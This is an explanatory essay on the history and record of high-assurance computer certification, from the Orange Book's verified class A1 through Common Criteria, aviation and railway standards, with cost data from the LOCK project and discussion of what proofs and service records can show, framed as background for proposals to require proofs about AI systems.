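# The track record of certification regimes that required formal high assurance

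## What the highest certificates demand and how to judge their record

High-assurance certification grades computer systems by the strength of the evidence that they do what their makers claim. The top grade requires the strictest evidence, which in several schemes includes mathematical proof. The US Department of Defense started the first large scheme in 1983, when it issued the security criteria known as the Orange Book. Railway authorities, Britain's Ministry of Defence, aviation regulators and an international group of security agencies have since run their own schemes.

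Buyers and regulators have required this sort of evidence for four decades, and the resulting certificates form a rough natural experiment. It offers evidence on how many products pass, what the work costs, and whether the products hold up afterwards. These results matter now because some people want to require developers to prove properties of AI systems. But the experiment had very poor controls, which limits how far anyone can trust the results.

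In a certification regime, somebody writes a standard, a developer builds a product and produces the evidence the standard calls for, an evaluator checks that evidence, and an authority signs the certificate. A buyer or a law must also give the developer a reason to seek certification. *Computers at Risk* (1991), a National Research Council study of American computer security, raised the concern that few people outside the Defense Department, which made evaluation mandatory, saw the point of it.

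An assurance level grades the evidence about a product, not how much the product does or even how secure it is. The National Research Council committee illustrated this with two painted picnic tables that look identical, though only one is made of treated lumber. In its second example, two teams produce the same program, but only one team has security clearances, a guarded building and extensive documentation. That team gets the higher rating because it gives the evaluator more evidence, although the committee conceded that the other team's program is not necessarily less secure.

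### Specification, proof and the trusted computing base

A file server for an office that handles secrets might give every user a clearance from 0 to 255 and every document a label on the same scale. Its policy is that nobody may have a document open if the document's label is higher than their clearance.

A *formal specification* is a description of what the server must do, written in a language with mathematical meaning. Here it might consist of a set Open of user-document pairs (u, d) and two operations. open(u, d) adds (u, d) to Open only if clearance(u) ≥ label(d), and relabel(d, n) changes the label of document d to n.

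A *design proof* shows that the specification satisfies the policy. Here the policy becomes the condition that clearance(u) ≥ label(d) for every pair (u, d) in Open. The condition holds when the server starts, because Open is empty. Before the design counts as correct, someone must prove for each operation that if the condition holds before the operation, it also holds afterwards. Each formula to be proved is called a *proof obligation*. The open operation passes. The relabel operation fails, because a clerk with clearance 10 may be reading a document labelled 5 when a manager raises the label to 200. The designer must change relabel to also close the document for anyone whose clearance is now too low. Nobody can complete the proof without handling this sequence, which a tester might never try.

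A *code proof* shows that the program satisfies the specification. If the programmer stores labels in a signed byte, which holds numbers from −128 to 127, the label 200 becomes −56, the check 10 ≥ −56 passes, and the clerk gets the document. The design proof is still valid because it doesn't cover the program.

Even a code proof covers only part of what can go wrong. The *trusted computing base* is all the hardware and software that the system's security depends on, and here it includes the compiler, the processor and the login program that identifies the clerk. In principle, a chain of proofs could run from the policy through the source code and compiled code to the firmware and hardware. In 1991 the National Research Council judged that the technology of the day could not do this, and warned that a chain that stops short of the compiled code leaves many openings for deliberate subversion.

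### Five top levels compared

The table lists the highest levels in the main schemes. "Semi-formal" means a fixed notation with defined meanings but no mathematical foundation. EAL (Evaluation Assurance Level) is the scale from 1 to 7 in the Common Criteria, the international successor to the Orange Book. SIL4 (Safety Integrity Level 4) is the strictest level in the railway standards, and DO-178C is the guidance for civil aircraft software.

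| Level | Formal work | Link from design to code | Status of the formal work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A1 (Orange Book) | Policy model with proof; formal top-level specification; formal analysis of covert channels (hidden routes for leaking data) | Informal mapping to source code; penetration testing | Obligatory |
| EAL6 (Common Criteria) | Formal model of selected security policies; semi-formal specification and design | Complete mapping to the implementation; testing against a highly capable attacker | Obligatory for the policy model only |
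| EAL7 (Common Criteria) | As EAL6, plus a formal specification, a formal high-level design and formal correspondence | As EAL6, plus independent confirmation of all the developer's tests | Obligatory |
| Level A (DO-178C) | None necessary | Tests showing that each condition in a decision can change its outcome; independent checks | Allowed in place of some testing |
| SIL4 (EN 50128, EN 50716) | Formal methods among the listed techniques | Testing, analysis and independent assessment | Highly recommended |

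No level in this table requires developers to prove the code correct, which surprises people who take "verified" to mean that the program itself was verified. At all five levels, reviewers and testers would have to catch the signed byte in the file server.

The National Research Council summarised Class A1 as having the same functions as the class below, B3, with added confidence from formal specification and verification of the design. A developer had to prove that the policy model was consistent and write the top-level specification formally, but the proof connecting the two could be informal wherever no verification tool existed. The Orange Book put proof of the source code in a separate section on what might lie beyond A1, most of which it considered out of reach at the time.

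The Common Criteria (2022) requires a formal specification and a formal high-level design for EAL7, but mentions them only in the list of components. The paragraph above that list, on the level's objectives, repeats the EAL6 wording about a semi-formal specification and design. Unlike an Orange Book class, an EAL does not specify what the product must do. The developer sets that out in a separate document, the security target, and the EAL applies only to the evidence that the product meets it.

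The railway standards strongly encourage techniques rated "highly recommended" but do not require them. A developer at SIL4 may omit formal methods and document the reasons for using something else. The rating also covers techniques of rather different value. IEC 61508, the general industrial safety standard behind the railway ones, gives the same rating to probabilistic testing for validating software at SIL4. Yet, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out, the same standard acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

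Aviation is even more permissive. A developer can reach Level A without using formal methods, and the supplement DO-333 lets developers claim credit for proofs in place of certain tests.

Only A1, EAL7 and part of EAL6 provide direct evidence about what happens when an authority makes formal work compulsory. A railway supplier may prove its software mainly because of a customer's preference or its own habits rather than the standard. The safety record of Level A software mostly reflects careful testing and review. Both are only partly evidence about mandates, but they still show what proof can do for people who choose it and how well others manage without it.

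### Why a clean record can mislead

The record covers few products, so even unbroken success is limited evidence that the next one will succeed. Suppose that a method has produced four products and all four met their reliability target. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate that, for an observer who starts out knowing nothing, the chance of another success after n successes in n attempts is (n+1)/(n+2). The fifth product therefore has a 5/6 chance of meeting its target. They thought that even this was probably optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of resemblance between programs.

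The products that reach the top levels are also unusual. According to the Common Criteria, EAL4 is the highest level that a developer is likely to be able to afford for an existing product line, and EAL7 is currently practical only for products with "tightly focused security functionality" that lends itself to extensive formal analysis. Products above EAL4 therefore tend to be designed with the certificate in mind, and those at EAL7 are small. Small programs have fewer bugs even without a proof. If an EAL7 device has a better record than a general-purpose operating system, this is partly because of the proof and partly because the device does very little, and you can't tell from the record alone how much each contributed.

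Products also differ greatly in their exposure to attack. A device kept in a few guarded government buildings and a chip carried by millions of people may both have no known flaws, but many more people have had the chance to attack the chip. An absence of reported flaws is evidence of security only if capable people looked for them, had access to the product and were free to publish what they found.

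The firm that sells a product is often best placed to count its failures, but it has an interest in reporting few. A claim of "no failures in service" is of little use unless it gives the number of hours, the number of installations and a definition of failure. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the history of software engineering is full of very strong claims for particular methods, usually with little evidence.

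### How much failure-free service can prove

Leaving those worries aside, if a system has run for T hours without failure in conditions typical of its future use, what failure rate does that rule out?

Assume that failures arrive at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). A cautious observer might reject any value of λ that would have made such a clean run less than 5% likely. The borderline case is

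e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/T ≈ 3/T.

If a system has run without failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about three divided by the number of hours it has run. Ten million failure-free hours therefore support a claim of no more than 3 failures in 10 million hours. The figure people quote most often for critical aircraft systems is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Supporting that figure with the same confidence would take three billion failure-free hours, 300 times as many. A fleet of a thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years to collect them.

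Littlewood and Strigini argued that a limit of one failure in a billion hours is not excessive. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. Regulators had left software faults out of the figure, but Littlewood and Strigini saw no good reason to exempt software when the rest of the risk assessment was quantified. They also calculated that an observer with no prior knowledge who sees T hours without failure should give only even odds that the next T hours will be free of failure. Such an observer would have to see a billion hours without failure before giving even odds on another billion.

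In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long a tester would wait, on average, to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The wait is over a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli observed that budgets for systems of this kind rarely allow for more than ten copies.

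Two apparent ways round this still require an impossible amount of testing. One is to fix bugs as they turn up and extrapolate the improvement. When Butler and Finelli did this with data from six experimental programs, they found that removing the last bug before reaching the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing, depending on the program. The other is to have three teams write separate versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, with 27 versions of one program and a million test inputs, found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Showing that joint failures are rare enough in a particular system takes as much testing as before.

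Unlike testing, proof does not require waiting for evidence to accumulate, so in principle it could support claims that testing cannot. Littlewood and Strigini saw two difficulties. Proofs can contain mistakes, though they expected better techniques to reduce this problem greatly. More fundamentally, a proof concerns a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that description may not match the world. They allowed that proof might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but said that in 1993 it could not yet do so for any problem.

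The same arithmetic limits any comparison between methods. Butler and Finelli pointed out that experiments can show whether formal verification works better than, say, voting among versions only for systems of low or moderate reliability. More reliable systems fail too rarely to measure, so the choice between methods has to rest on extrapolation or a non-experimental argument. A service record can't show that a method achieves very high reliability, though it can expose a bad method fairly quickly.

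Regulators have known this for a long time and have mostly worked around it. The aviation guidance sets no numerical target for software, because a search for a trustworthy way to estimate the probability of errors remaining after verification found none. British nuclear regulators instead limited the reliability that could be claimed. Under their 1991 draft guidance, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, a plant's safety case could never assume that critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence. Any further safety had to come from separate protection systems.

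## The Orange Book's verified class and the systems that reached it, 1983 to 1999

Time-sharing, which let many people use one computer at once, spread in the 1960s and put secret and unclassified data in the same memory. The US armed forces had no machine they trusted to keep the two apart. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger's *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (1997), a panel led by the consultant James Anderson told the Air Force in 1972 that the lack of such a machine was costing it $100 million a year. Teams that tried to break into existing systems had succeeded every time, and patching the holes they found was probably futile.

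The panel proposed to build systems around a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data. *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Schaefer's memoir of helping to write the Orange Book, quotes the panel's three conditions for the mechanism: it must be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The part of an operating system that does this is the *security kernel*. Researchers liked to say that if the good guys wrote the kernel, an enemy could write everything else and the system would still be secure.

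### The policy to be proved

Between 1972 and 1976, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE, a non-profit that advised the Air Force, worked out what such a kernel should enforce. Under their first rule, "no read up", nobody may read a document above their clearance, as in the file server example.

Forbidding people to read above their clearance isn't enough once programs act on their behalf. Suppose an enemy has tampered with a text editor, and someone with a top-secret clearance uses it. The editor can read top-secret files because its user can. It secretly copies one into an unclassified file, which the enemy's agent then opens. No one has read above their clearance, but the secret has leaked. Bell and LaPadula therefore added the *-property (pronounced "star property"), or "no write down". If a program can read object a and write to object b at the same time, then level(b) must be ≥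 level(a).

They also proved that security in this sense is inductive, so a designer can check each operation separately, as with the file server. This made the model attractive to people who wanted to do the proof by machine.

Real systems soon needed exceptions to the strict rules. A program that has read a top-secret document can't send an unclassified one to the unclassified printer without breaking the *-property, so the rules don't allow a shared print program. Designers exempted such programs as "trusted subjects" and had to show separately that each one behaved properly.

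In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory pointed out another weakness in the model. He described an imaginary System Z, which answers any request by moving every user and every file to the lowest security level, and claimed that the theorem could be used to prove this system secure. The file server has the same problem, because a manager can relabel every document 0 without violating its policy. Specialists disagreed about whether System Z refuted the model, but it illustrates how a correct proof can establish the wrong property.

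### From funding secure systems to grading products

At first the government paid people to build secure systems. The Air Force planned to rebuild Multics, a time-sharing system, around a kernel, but the money ran out in 1976. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, kept several other projects going, with disappointing results. A team at the research institute SRI wrote a 400-page specification for its Provably Secure Operating System, and after seven years suggested that the initials might stand for "potentially secure operating system". Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, verified 35 to 40 per cent of a kernel and never finished. The contract for Autodin II, a secure military network, led to a court fight over what "formal specification" meant. The network fell two and a half years behind schedule, and the Defense Department cancelled it in 1982.

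By then the department had changed its approach. Steve Walker, who had run ARPA's computer security research, moved to the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1978 and promoted a plan in which manufacturers would build secure products for general sale and a government centre would grade them. Lipner, who had reviewed the Orange Book himself, writes in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that he could not establish what prompted the change. He notes that manufacturers disliked the new plan less than having to build to government specifications. Walker wanted to put the centre in a civilian agency, the National Bureau of Standards. Bobby Inman, who directed the National Security Agency (NSA), pounded his desk and said he would go to the President to prevent it. The centre opened inside the NSA in 1981.

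In 1979, Grace Nibaldi of MITRE proposed a scale for rating the security of computer systems, with levels from 0 to 6. Only the top three levels required proof. Level 4 required a proof that the design satisfied the security model. Level 5 extended the proof to the source code, and Level 6 added analysis of the compiled code and verification of the hardware mechanisms that security relied on. Nibaldi expected hardware verification to remain infeasible throughout the 1980s.

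The centre's first public draft, in May 1982, had eight classes, from D through C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 and A1 to A2. Some people at MITRE wanted to let each developer choose the requirements that suited its product instead. Roger Schell, the Air Force officer who had commissioned the Anderson report and was now the centre's deputy director, argued for a single scale. He said procurement officers knew how to specify a purchase but not how to compare technical designs. He won, and the centre published the Orange Book on 15 August 1983. It became a Defense Department standard in December 1985.

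### What an A1 applicant had to do

*Trusted Product Evaluations*, the official guide from the renamed National Computer Security Center, sets out the procedure. A manufacturer approached the NSA, signed a memorandum of understanding, and could get help from the centre during development before the formal evaluation began. If the product passed, the centre added it to the Evaluated Products List, which government buyers consulted.

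An applicant for A1 first wrote a formal policy model, normally a version of Bell and LaPadula's rules, and proved it consistent. The applicant then wrote a formal top-level specification of the operations that the trusted computing base offered to other programs, including their effects and error messages.

The applicant then had to show that the specification obeyed the model, using a proof tool that the centre had endorsed. The three endorsed tools were Gypsy from the University of Texas, the Hierarchical Development Methodology from SRI, and the Formal Development Methodology from the System Development Corporation. They automated part of the work, but skilled people had to guide them. The team verifying SCOMP, the first system to reach A1, found the tools slow, hard to use and unable to process a complex specification completely, so it did many parts by hand. Clark Weissman, who worked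 on Blacker, a later A1 system, reported that his team wrote and proved its specifications about three times on average before it got the level of detail right.

Walker thought endorsement made the tools worse. The centre had their developers convert them to run on its Multics machine while everyone else was moving to stand-alone computers, and export controls then restricted who could use them.

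The applicant also had to look for covert channels, which the policy model doesn't cover. Suppose a top-secret program and an unclassified program can both open the same unclassified file, and the system blocks writing while anyone is reading. The top-secret program can't write to the file, but it can open it to send a 1 and leave it closed to send a 0. The other program receives each bit by trying to write and seeing whether the system refuses. Tools could search a formal specification for such flows. Designers couldn't remove all the channels without badly slowing the machine, so they tried to reduce their data rates to a level the evaluators would accept.

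The applicant identified the code that implemented each part of the specification and argued informally that the two matched. Testers then tried to break into the system.

Finally, the customer needed a way to check that nobody had altered the product during delivery. Aesec, which now sells GEMSOS, another A1 system, describes one solution in *Operating System Security Advantages of GEMSOS Security Kernel Over Other Kernels* (2017). The supplier attaches a cryptographic seal to each copy of the software, and the receiving machine rejects any copy whose seal is not intact.

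A system could meet the structural and proof requirements for A1 and still fail, because each class also required the features of the classes below it. KVM/370, a secure version of an IBM system, was one of four examples of a likely A1 product in the Orange Book's draft. Schaefer writes that it met those requirements but could not tell which person inside a shared virtual machine had opened a file, as the lower class C2 required. It would have received a D. Of the four examples, only SCOMP reached A1.

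### Why class A2 disappeared

Class A2 would have required a machine-checked proof of the code. It remained in the drafts until January 1983. Schaefer recalls that it was then removed because it made no sense to define a class that nobody could reach and that would have to be redefined if anyone ever could. At least one government contract specified an A2 product anyway, so that the purchase would not become obsolete.

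One of the few code proofs that anyone had finished covered the Encrypted Packet Interface, a program of just over 4,000 lines verified with Gypsy. In 1987, William Young and John McHugh used that project as a benchmark to estimate that a highly trained specialist could verify perhaps two to six lines of code a day. They thought there were fewer than 200 such specialists. SCOMP had about 10,000 lines of code in its kernel and another 10,000 lines of trusted software outside it. At that rate, one person would have needed between 3,300 and 10,000 working days, or roughly 15 to 45 years, to prove all of it. A large team could have finished sooner, but the work would have occupied a good part of the world's specialists on one product.

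That left design proof as the strictest requirement, and people in the field disagreed sharply about its value. Robert Boyer and J Moore, who had built one of the best-known automatic theorem provers, argued in 1985 that a program with a verified design deserves no trust until someone shows that the running program follows that design. They most distrusted projects in which one team wrote the code while another wrote the specification and proved properties of it. They called this a "travesty of mathematical proof" and complained that the Defense Department had published standards authorising it.

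Peter Neumann, who had worked on the SRI operating system, thought that proving everything from the hardware up was unrealistic. He said that by the time an evaluator finished with a product, the vendor would be three or four versions ahead. He also considered code proof irrelevant if the specification was wrong, since it would only show that the program correctly implemented a bad design. He thought the purpose of a design proof was to find flaws in the design, and that effort there would bring benefits soonest.

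Events at the System Development Corporation support Boyer and Moore's complaint. In its early projects, the company first gave formal specifications to ordinary programmers, who couldn't understand them, and then hired mathematicians to do the work separately. The programmers finished first. They had departed from the written design without updating it, so the mathematicians had to derive their specification from the finished code. A proof done in that order can still expose a flaw, but it comes too late to guide the design, and Neumann wanted proofs mainly for that guidance.

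The company did better on Blacker. It taught the programmers the formal notation and had the mathematicians check all the design documents and later the code, and they found problems early. This answered part of the criticism without a code proof. But the link between design and program now depended on people reading carefully for many hours, and part of the appeal of proof had been avoiding that dependence.

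### The four systems

The centre completed 76 evaluations from 1984 to 1998, four of them at A1, according to the yearly table Lipner drew from the Evaluated Products List. Accounts differ on which systems these were. MacKenzie and Pottinger date Blacker's A1 rating to 1991. Richard Smith, an engineer on LOCK, another high-assurance project, names only SCOMP, Boeing's MLS LAN and GEMSOS.

Smith may have left Blacker out because the list was meant for commercial products and Blacker was built for the Defense Department's own network. If Blacker was on the list, each of the four systems accounts for one evaluation. If it was not, one of the other three must have passed twice, which is quite possible because Lipner warns that his figures include repeat evaluations of several products. The yearly totals are consistent with one A1 evaluation in the mid-1980s, one in 1991 and two in 1994, which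 fits both explanations, and both give four distinct systems.

**SCOMP**, Honeywell's Secure Communications Processor, began as a secure front end for the planned Multics rebuild, handling traffic between the mainframe and its terminals. ARPA kept the project going after the Air Force's money ran out, and Honeywell turned SCOMP into a small computer with its own security kernel and a Unix-like operating system. In 1982 the centre was already evaluating products against drafts of the Orange Book, and it named SCOMP as a likely A1 system. It awarded the rating in 1985. Honeywell corrected technical problems that came up during the evaluation, but Schaefer says that arguments about what the Orange Book's wording meant also took a great deal of time. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original version. Later versions went through further evaluations in the 1990s, and a descendant called STOP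 was still on sale in 2014.

**Boeing's MLS LAN** was a multilevel secure local area network, which carried data of different classifications for people with different clearances. Much less is publicly known about it than about the other systems. Neither MacKenzie and Pottinger nor Lipner describes its evaluation or its users, so it provides little evidence beyond the fact that it reached the class.

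**GEMSOS** is a general-purpose security kernel that other firms can build into their products. Schell developed it in the mid-1980s, after helping to write the criteria it would have to meet. It relies on Intel processors to divide memory into segments and give programs four levels of privilege. The NSA rated it as part of the Gemini Trusted Network Processor. The evaluation covered Intel's 486 chip, which went on sale in 1989, so the rating came several years after SCOMP's. Schaefer calls it an "M-component", a network part that enforces only the mandatory rules on clearances and labels and leaves other functions, such as identifying users, to other parts.

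**Blacker** was a set of devices for protecting traffic on the Defense Data Network, the military's long-distance computer network. The System Development Corporation began work on it in 1984, and it received A1, the highest rating, in 1991 after what Weissman described as five years of very detailed evaluation. The formal design proof covered the rules on clearances and labels but not the communications security functions, which include encryption. The developers had considered a policy that covered both but concluded that it was beyond the state of the art and more than A1 required.

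*Composing a High-Assurance Infrastructure Out of TCB Components*, by Heckman, Schell and Reed, adds that the NSA used GEMSOS in Blacker to manage and distribute encryption keys. One of the four systems contained the kernel of another, so they were not four independent trials of the method.

### How they fared in use

Schell made the boldest claim about their security. Aesec, where he worked, quotes him as saying that at least half a dozen operating systems built on security kernels ran for years, some for decades, against nation-state adversaries "without a single reported security patch". He was selling one of these kernels, and the claim includes no number of machines or hours of service. It also covers more than the four A1 systems.

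Few outsiders could examine the A1 systems. Fewer than 30 of the original SCOMPs existed, the formal specifications of Blacker's devices were classified Secret or higher, and A1 operating systems were under strict export controls. Blacker's most likely attackers worked for foreign intelligence services and would have had good reason to hide a successful attack. Schell may well be right that the kernels held up, but outsiders would probably have heard much the same thing if the kernels had failed.

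Lipner is much less positive about evaluation in general. He writes that when independent researchers began looking for flaws in commercial products in the late 1990s, evaluated products did no better than others. That result is damaging for the Orange Book as a whole, but it is little evidence about A1, because 60 of the 76 evaluations in his table were at C2 or B1, which required no proofs about the design.

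## What class A1 cost and why few customers bought it

The best cost data for class A1 come from LOCK, the Logical Coprocessing Kernel, which never received the rating. The National Computer Security Center started the project to meet or exceed the A1 requirements, and Honeywell won the contract in 1987. Two years later Honeywell spun the team off as a small company, Secure Computing Corporation. By 1992 the work had cost about $23 million.

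Because the government was paying, the engineers had to record their hours against more than 300 tasks, and federal auditors checked the records. In *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System*, Smith (2001) sorted those hours into categories and compared them with the flaws each kind of work uncovered. He worked for Secure Computing, but he reports many findings that are unfavorable to its product.

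LOCK was a time-sharing system whose users sat at text terminals. Its trusted computing base had about 116,000 lines of C, compared with SCOMP's 20,000 or so. The designers ran a customised version of Unix on top of the trusted computing base, not inside it, so that nobody had to verify Unix.

### Where the hours went

| Work on LOCK's software | Hours |
|---|---|
| System engineering | 28,848 |
| Trusted computing base: design, coding, unit tests | 64,448 |
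| Trusted computing base: formal assurance | 37,581 |
| Unix layer | 18,250 |
| Encryption software | 19,490 |
| Assurance of the encryption software | 6,582 |
| Integration and testing | 36,192 |
| Total | 211,391 |

Formal assurance took 21,635 hours of writing specifications and supporting lemmas, 9,217 hours of matching the specification to the source code, and 6,729 hours of proof and covert channel analysis. These 37,581 hours added 58% to the 64,448 hours otherwise spent on the trusted computing base.

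High-assurance tasks took 44,163 hours across the whole programme. They consisted of the formal work and 6,582 hours of documents and analyses that the government required for military encryption. The rest of the work took 167,228 hours, so high assurance added 26% to the hours.

The 58% figure probably overstates the extra work, because it leaves system engineering and integration out of the trusted computing base's ordinary hours. Including all 65,040 of those shared hours would double the ordinary total to 129,488 and lower the figure to 29%. The right figure lies between the two, and the records don't allow a more exact estimate.

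Even 58% may understate what A1 costs, because the team matched the specification to the code only for the data structures and two of the system's services, and it skipped the formal evaluation. Smith explains that Secure Computing was new and struggling, and that the evaluators might have asked for expensive revisions to documents that other government reviewers had already seen. The company gave the documents directly to its customers instead.

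Other manufacturers' experience suggests that the company was right to worry. The centre's own draft had named IBM's security add-on RACF as an example of a C2 product, but RACF was rated only C1 when it was evaluated. Lipner describes evaluators who insisted on detailed design documents even for C2 and B1 products, where the Orange Book asked for very little. Manufacturers hired people to write documents their own developers never used. In 1988 someone on the centre's discussion forum defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

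Both percentages also exclude the cost of building LOCK as a separate system, with its own security processor and version of Unix. The 26% is relative to a hypothetical version of LOCK with the same design but less checking, whereas a customer would have compared LOCK with an ordinary Unix machine, whose maker could spread the development cost over many more buyers.

### What the formal work found

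The LOCK team did its assurance work mainly to find flaws in multilevel security, the enforcement of clearances and labels. The next table shows how the team found those flaws and how it divided its hours among the tasks that might reveal them.

| Task | Share of multilevel security flaws found | Share of hours |
|---|---|---|
| System specifications | 21% | 19% |
| Formal design specification | 25% | 27% |
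| Matching specification to code | 18% | 12% |
| Proof | 25% | 8% |
| Integration and testing | 11% | 34% |

The three formal tasks account for 68% of the flaws and 47% of the hours. Proof alone found many flaws per hour, but it requires a formal specification. Specification and proof together found half the flaws in a bit over a third of the hours. People found most of the remaining 18 percentage points by systematically comparing the specification with the program, which is closer to careful reading than to proof.

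The comparison is also unfair to testing. LOCK began as research, and its managers put formal assurance first when money was short. The team never systematically tested every kind of access across a set of security levels. When engineers on the follow-on project ran such tests, they found numerous flaws in the multilevel security mechanism. Some of these flaws had presumably survived LOCK's formal work, and catching them earlier through testing would have brought the formal share below 68%. More work matching specifications to code would have raised it.

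The follow-on was the Standard Mail Guard, which passes email between secret and unclassified networks. Turning LOCK into this product took about $9 million and two years, and the first guard went into service in 1994. Smith reports on a 90-day stretch of the project in which the developers, testers and assurance team found about 205 flaws. Only 24 of them, or 12%, concerned multilevel security and so were of the kind that formal work was designed to detect. (His abstract says 14%, but his table and text both say 12%.)

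The 68% is the share of LOCK's multilevel security flaws that formal work found, and the 12% is the share of all the guard's flaws that were multilevel security flaws, so the two figures are compatible. On the guard, specification and proof found 51% of the multilevel security flaws, almost the same share as they found on LOCK. That is about 12 of the guard's 205 flaws, or 6%. The assurance team also came across some flaws of other kinds, which brought its count to 39, or 19%. It put in between a third and a half as much effort as the testers.

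Nobody had written formal requirements for reliability or performance, so no proof could reveal a failure of either. Smith says that LOCK was still too unreliable for serious use when its proofs were complete. Roughly half the development effort on the guard went into making it faster and stopping it from crashing, and its acceptance test took over 500 hours. A buyer who cares only about leaks might still want the proofs, since a flaw count gives a crash the same weight as a leaked secret. Smith could not tell whether testing alone would have caught the flaws that mattered most for secrecy.

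A more basic problem was that the guard existed to pass approved messages from a secret network to an unclassified one, which the "no write down" rule forbids. Its designers therefore had to let the guard software bypass multilevel security. The proof for the first release showed that the system enforced multilevel security except where privileged software bypassed it, but customers were buying the machine to run that privileged software. Smith concedes that this made the formal analysis irrelevant. The proofs applied to the machine's actual job only in later releases, after the team extended the policy to specify how the guard itself should behave.

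### Digital's kernel for the VAX

Digital Equipment Corporation wanted an A1 system that could run the programs its customers already had. In *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*, Karger, Zurko and colleagues explain how they tried to build one.

The obvious approach was to write a small security kernel and put a layer on top that imitated VMS, the standard operating system for Digital's VAX computers. The team calculated that this layer would cost about as much to develop as VMS itself and would need updating whenever VMS changed. The team would also have had to write a second layer to meet growing demand for Unix.

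The team decided to imitate the computer instead of the operating system. Its kernel was a *virtual-machine monitor*, a program that makes one computer behave like several separate ones. Each virtual VAX could run its own copy of VMS or of Digital's Unix with relatively few changes. The kernel gave each virtual machine a security label and checked it when the machine tried to use a disk or another device. An attacker who took over the copy of VMS in one virtual machine could harm the others only through disks they shared. The hardware interface was simpler than VMS and changed less often, so the kernel would be cheaper to maintain.

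The VAX was not designed to support virtual machines. The kernel had to take control whenever a virtual machine tried to read or change the processor's privileged state, but some VAX instructions did this without transferring control to the kernel. Digital changed the processor's microcode, the low-level program that carries out each instruction, so that the kernel could take control in those cases. VMS also used all four of the processor's privilege levels, which left none for the kernel, so the engineers made the two most privileged levels of each virtual machine share one real level and reserved the most privileged real level for the kernel.

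By 1990 the kernel worked well enough that its developers did all their software development on it, with about 40 engineers and managers logged in on a typical day. The National Computer Security Center was analysing the design for an A1 rating, and the team was working on formal specifications and proofs. By this account, which comes from the people who built the system, the project was in much better shape than LOCK.

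Digital cancelled it that year. Lipner, who worked on it, attributes the cancellation to an insufficient market. Karger and colleagues had already called the market for A1 systems limited. They had also expected an A1 replacement for VMS to be subject to export controls and slower than the original, so Digital would have had to keep selling ordinary VMS.

The work also took so long that customers' needs changed. Digital started planning better security for the VAX in mid-1979, when users normally shared a large computer through terminals. By the time the kernel was nearly ready, customers were moving to networked desktop machines. LOCK had the same trouble. Smith writes that by 1991 it was "a solution looking for a problem". It had no graphics or windows, and it gained networking only near the end of the project.

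Cheaper hardware weakened the case for both systems. Multilevel security was meant to save an organisation from buying a separate computer for each level of secrecy. In a statement printed in *Exploratory Investigation of Hardware-Software for Highly Assured Multilevel Security (MLS)* (Neumann, 2024), Lipner says that as personal computers and networks got cheaper, buying separate machines became less painful than using a multilevel one.

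### "C2 by '92"

The centre had expected manufacturers to start at C2 and move up to higher classes, but by 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, had passed at B2 or above. IBM had built a B2 version of Xenix, a Unix for personal computers, but then gave it to Steve Walker's security firm instead of continuing to market it.

The centre turned to the bottom of the scale and adopted the slogan "C2 by '92". The policy behind the slogan dated from 1987, when a federal committee on information security told agencies to use C2 systems for national security information. A C2 system makes people log in, records what they do, lets the owner of a file decide who may read it, and clears old data from storage before reuse. It has no labels, so it can't stop Bell and LaPadula's tampered text editor.

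The policy worked, judged by the number of certificates. The centre completed 20 evaluations across all classes from 1984 to 1990 and 56 in the next eight years, counting repeats, including 17 in 1994 alone. Lipner points out that buyers complied more or less by default, because most manufacturers put their standard operating systems through C2 evaluation and an agency would have had trouble finding one that hadn't been evaluated. Systems already in progress at the higher classes were completed, but nobody started a new one at B2 or above.

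### Failure of method or failure of demand

Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good. He credits it with making manufacturers think about security and eventually leading to international cooperation on evaluation. But he also points to the years researchers and manufacturers spent on mandatory labels, formal models of them and documents nobody needed. The government was too small a customer to change how companies built their products, and nobody, including the government, valued the changes the Orange Book required.

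Heckman and colleagues, including Roger Schell, think the techniques behind A1 are "known and proven" and that the people responsible for critical infrastructure have disregarded them. Those people buy ordinary systems and patch them, but the group argues that patching can't keep up because attackers find unknown flaws faster than defenders do. The group says the first evaluation is slow and expensive, but that under the Orange Book's scheme for maintaining a rating, evaluators could approve an upgraded version in months or weeks. The group, which sells GEMSOS, offers no data on sales or on attacks that A1 systems withstood.

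Neumann partly blames government buyers. Multics had protection in the 1960s against buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory and may let an attacker take over. He complains that manufacturers ignored this protection for decades, as did government buyers, who could have set stricter requirements. His example is fair evidence that an unpopular security measure can still be useful. The record of purchases also supports him a little. Smith notes that the vast majority of manufacturers of multilevel systems chose B1, even though Defense Department guidance did not recommend B1 systems for multilevel use.

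But customers may have had a good reason not to ask. When the Naval Research Laboratory tried a military message system based on Bell and LaPadula's model, it found the system almost unusable. Someone who reads a secret message and wants to send an unclassified reply is trying to write to a lower classification level, so the system makes them go through a special procedure for something they do every day.

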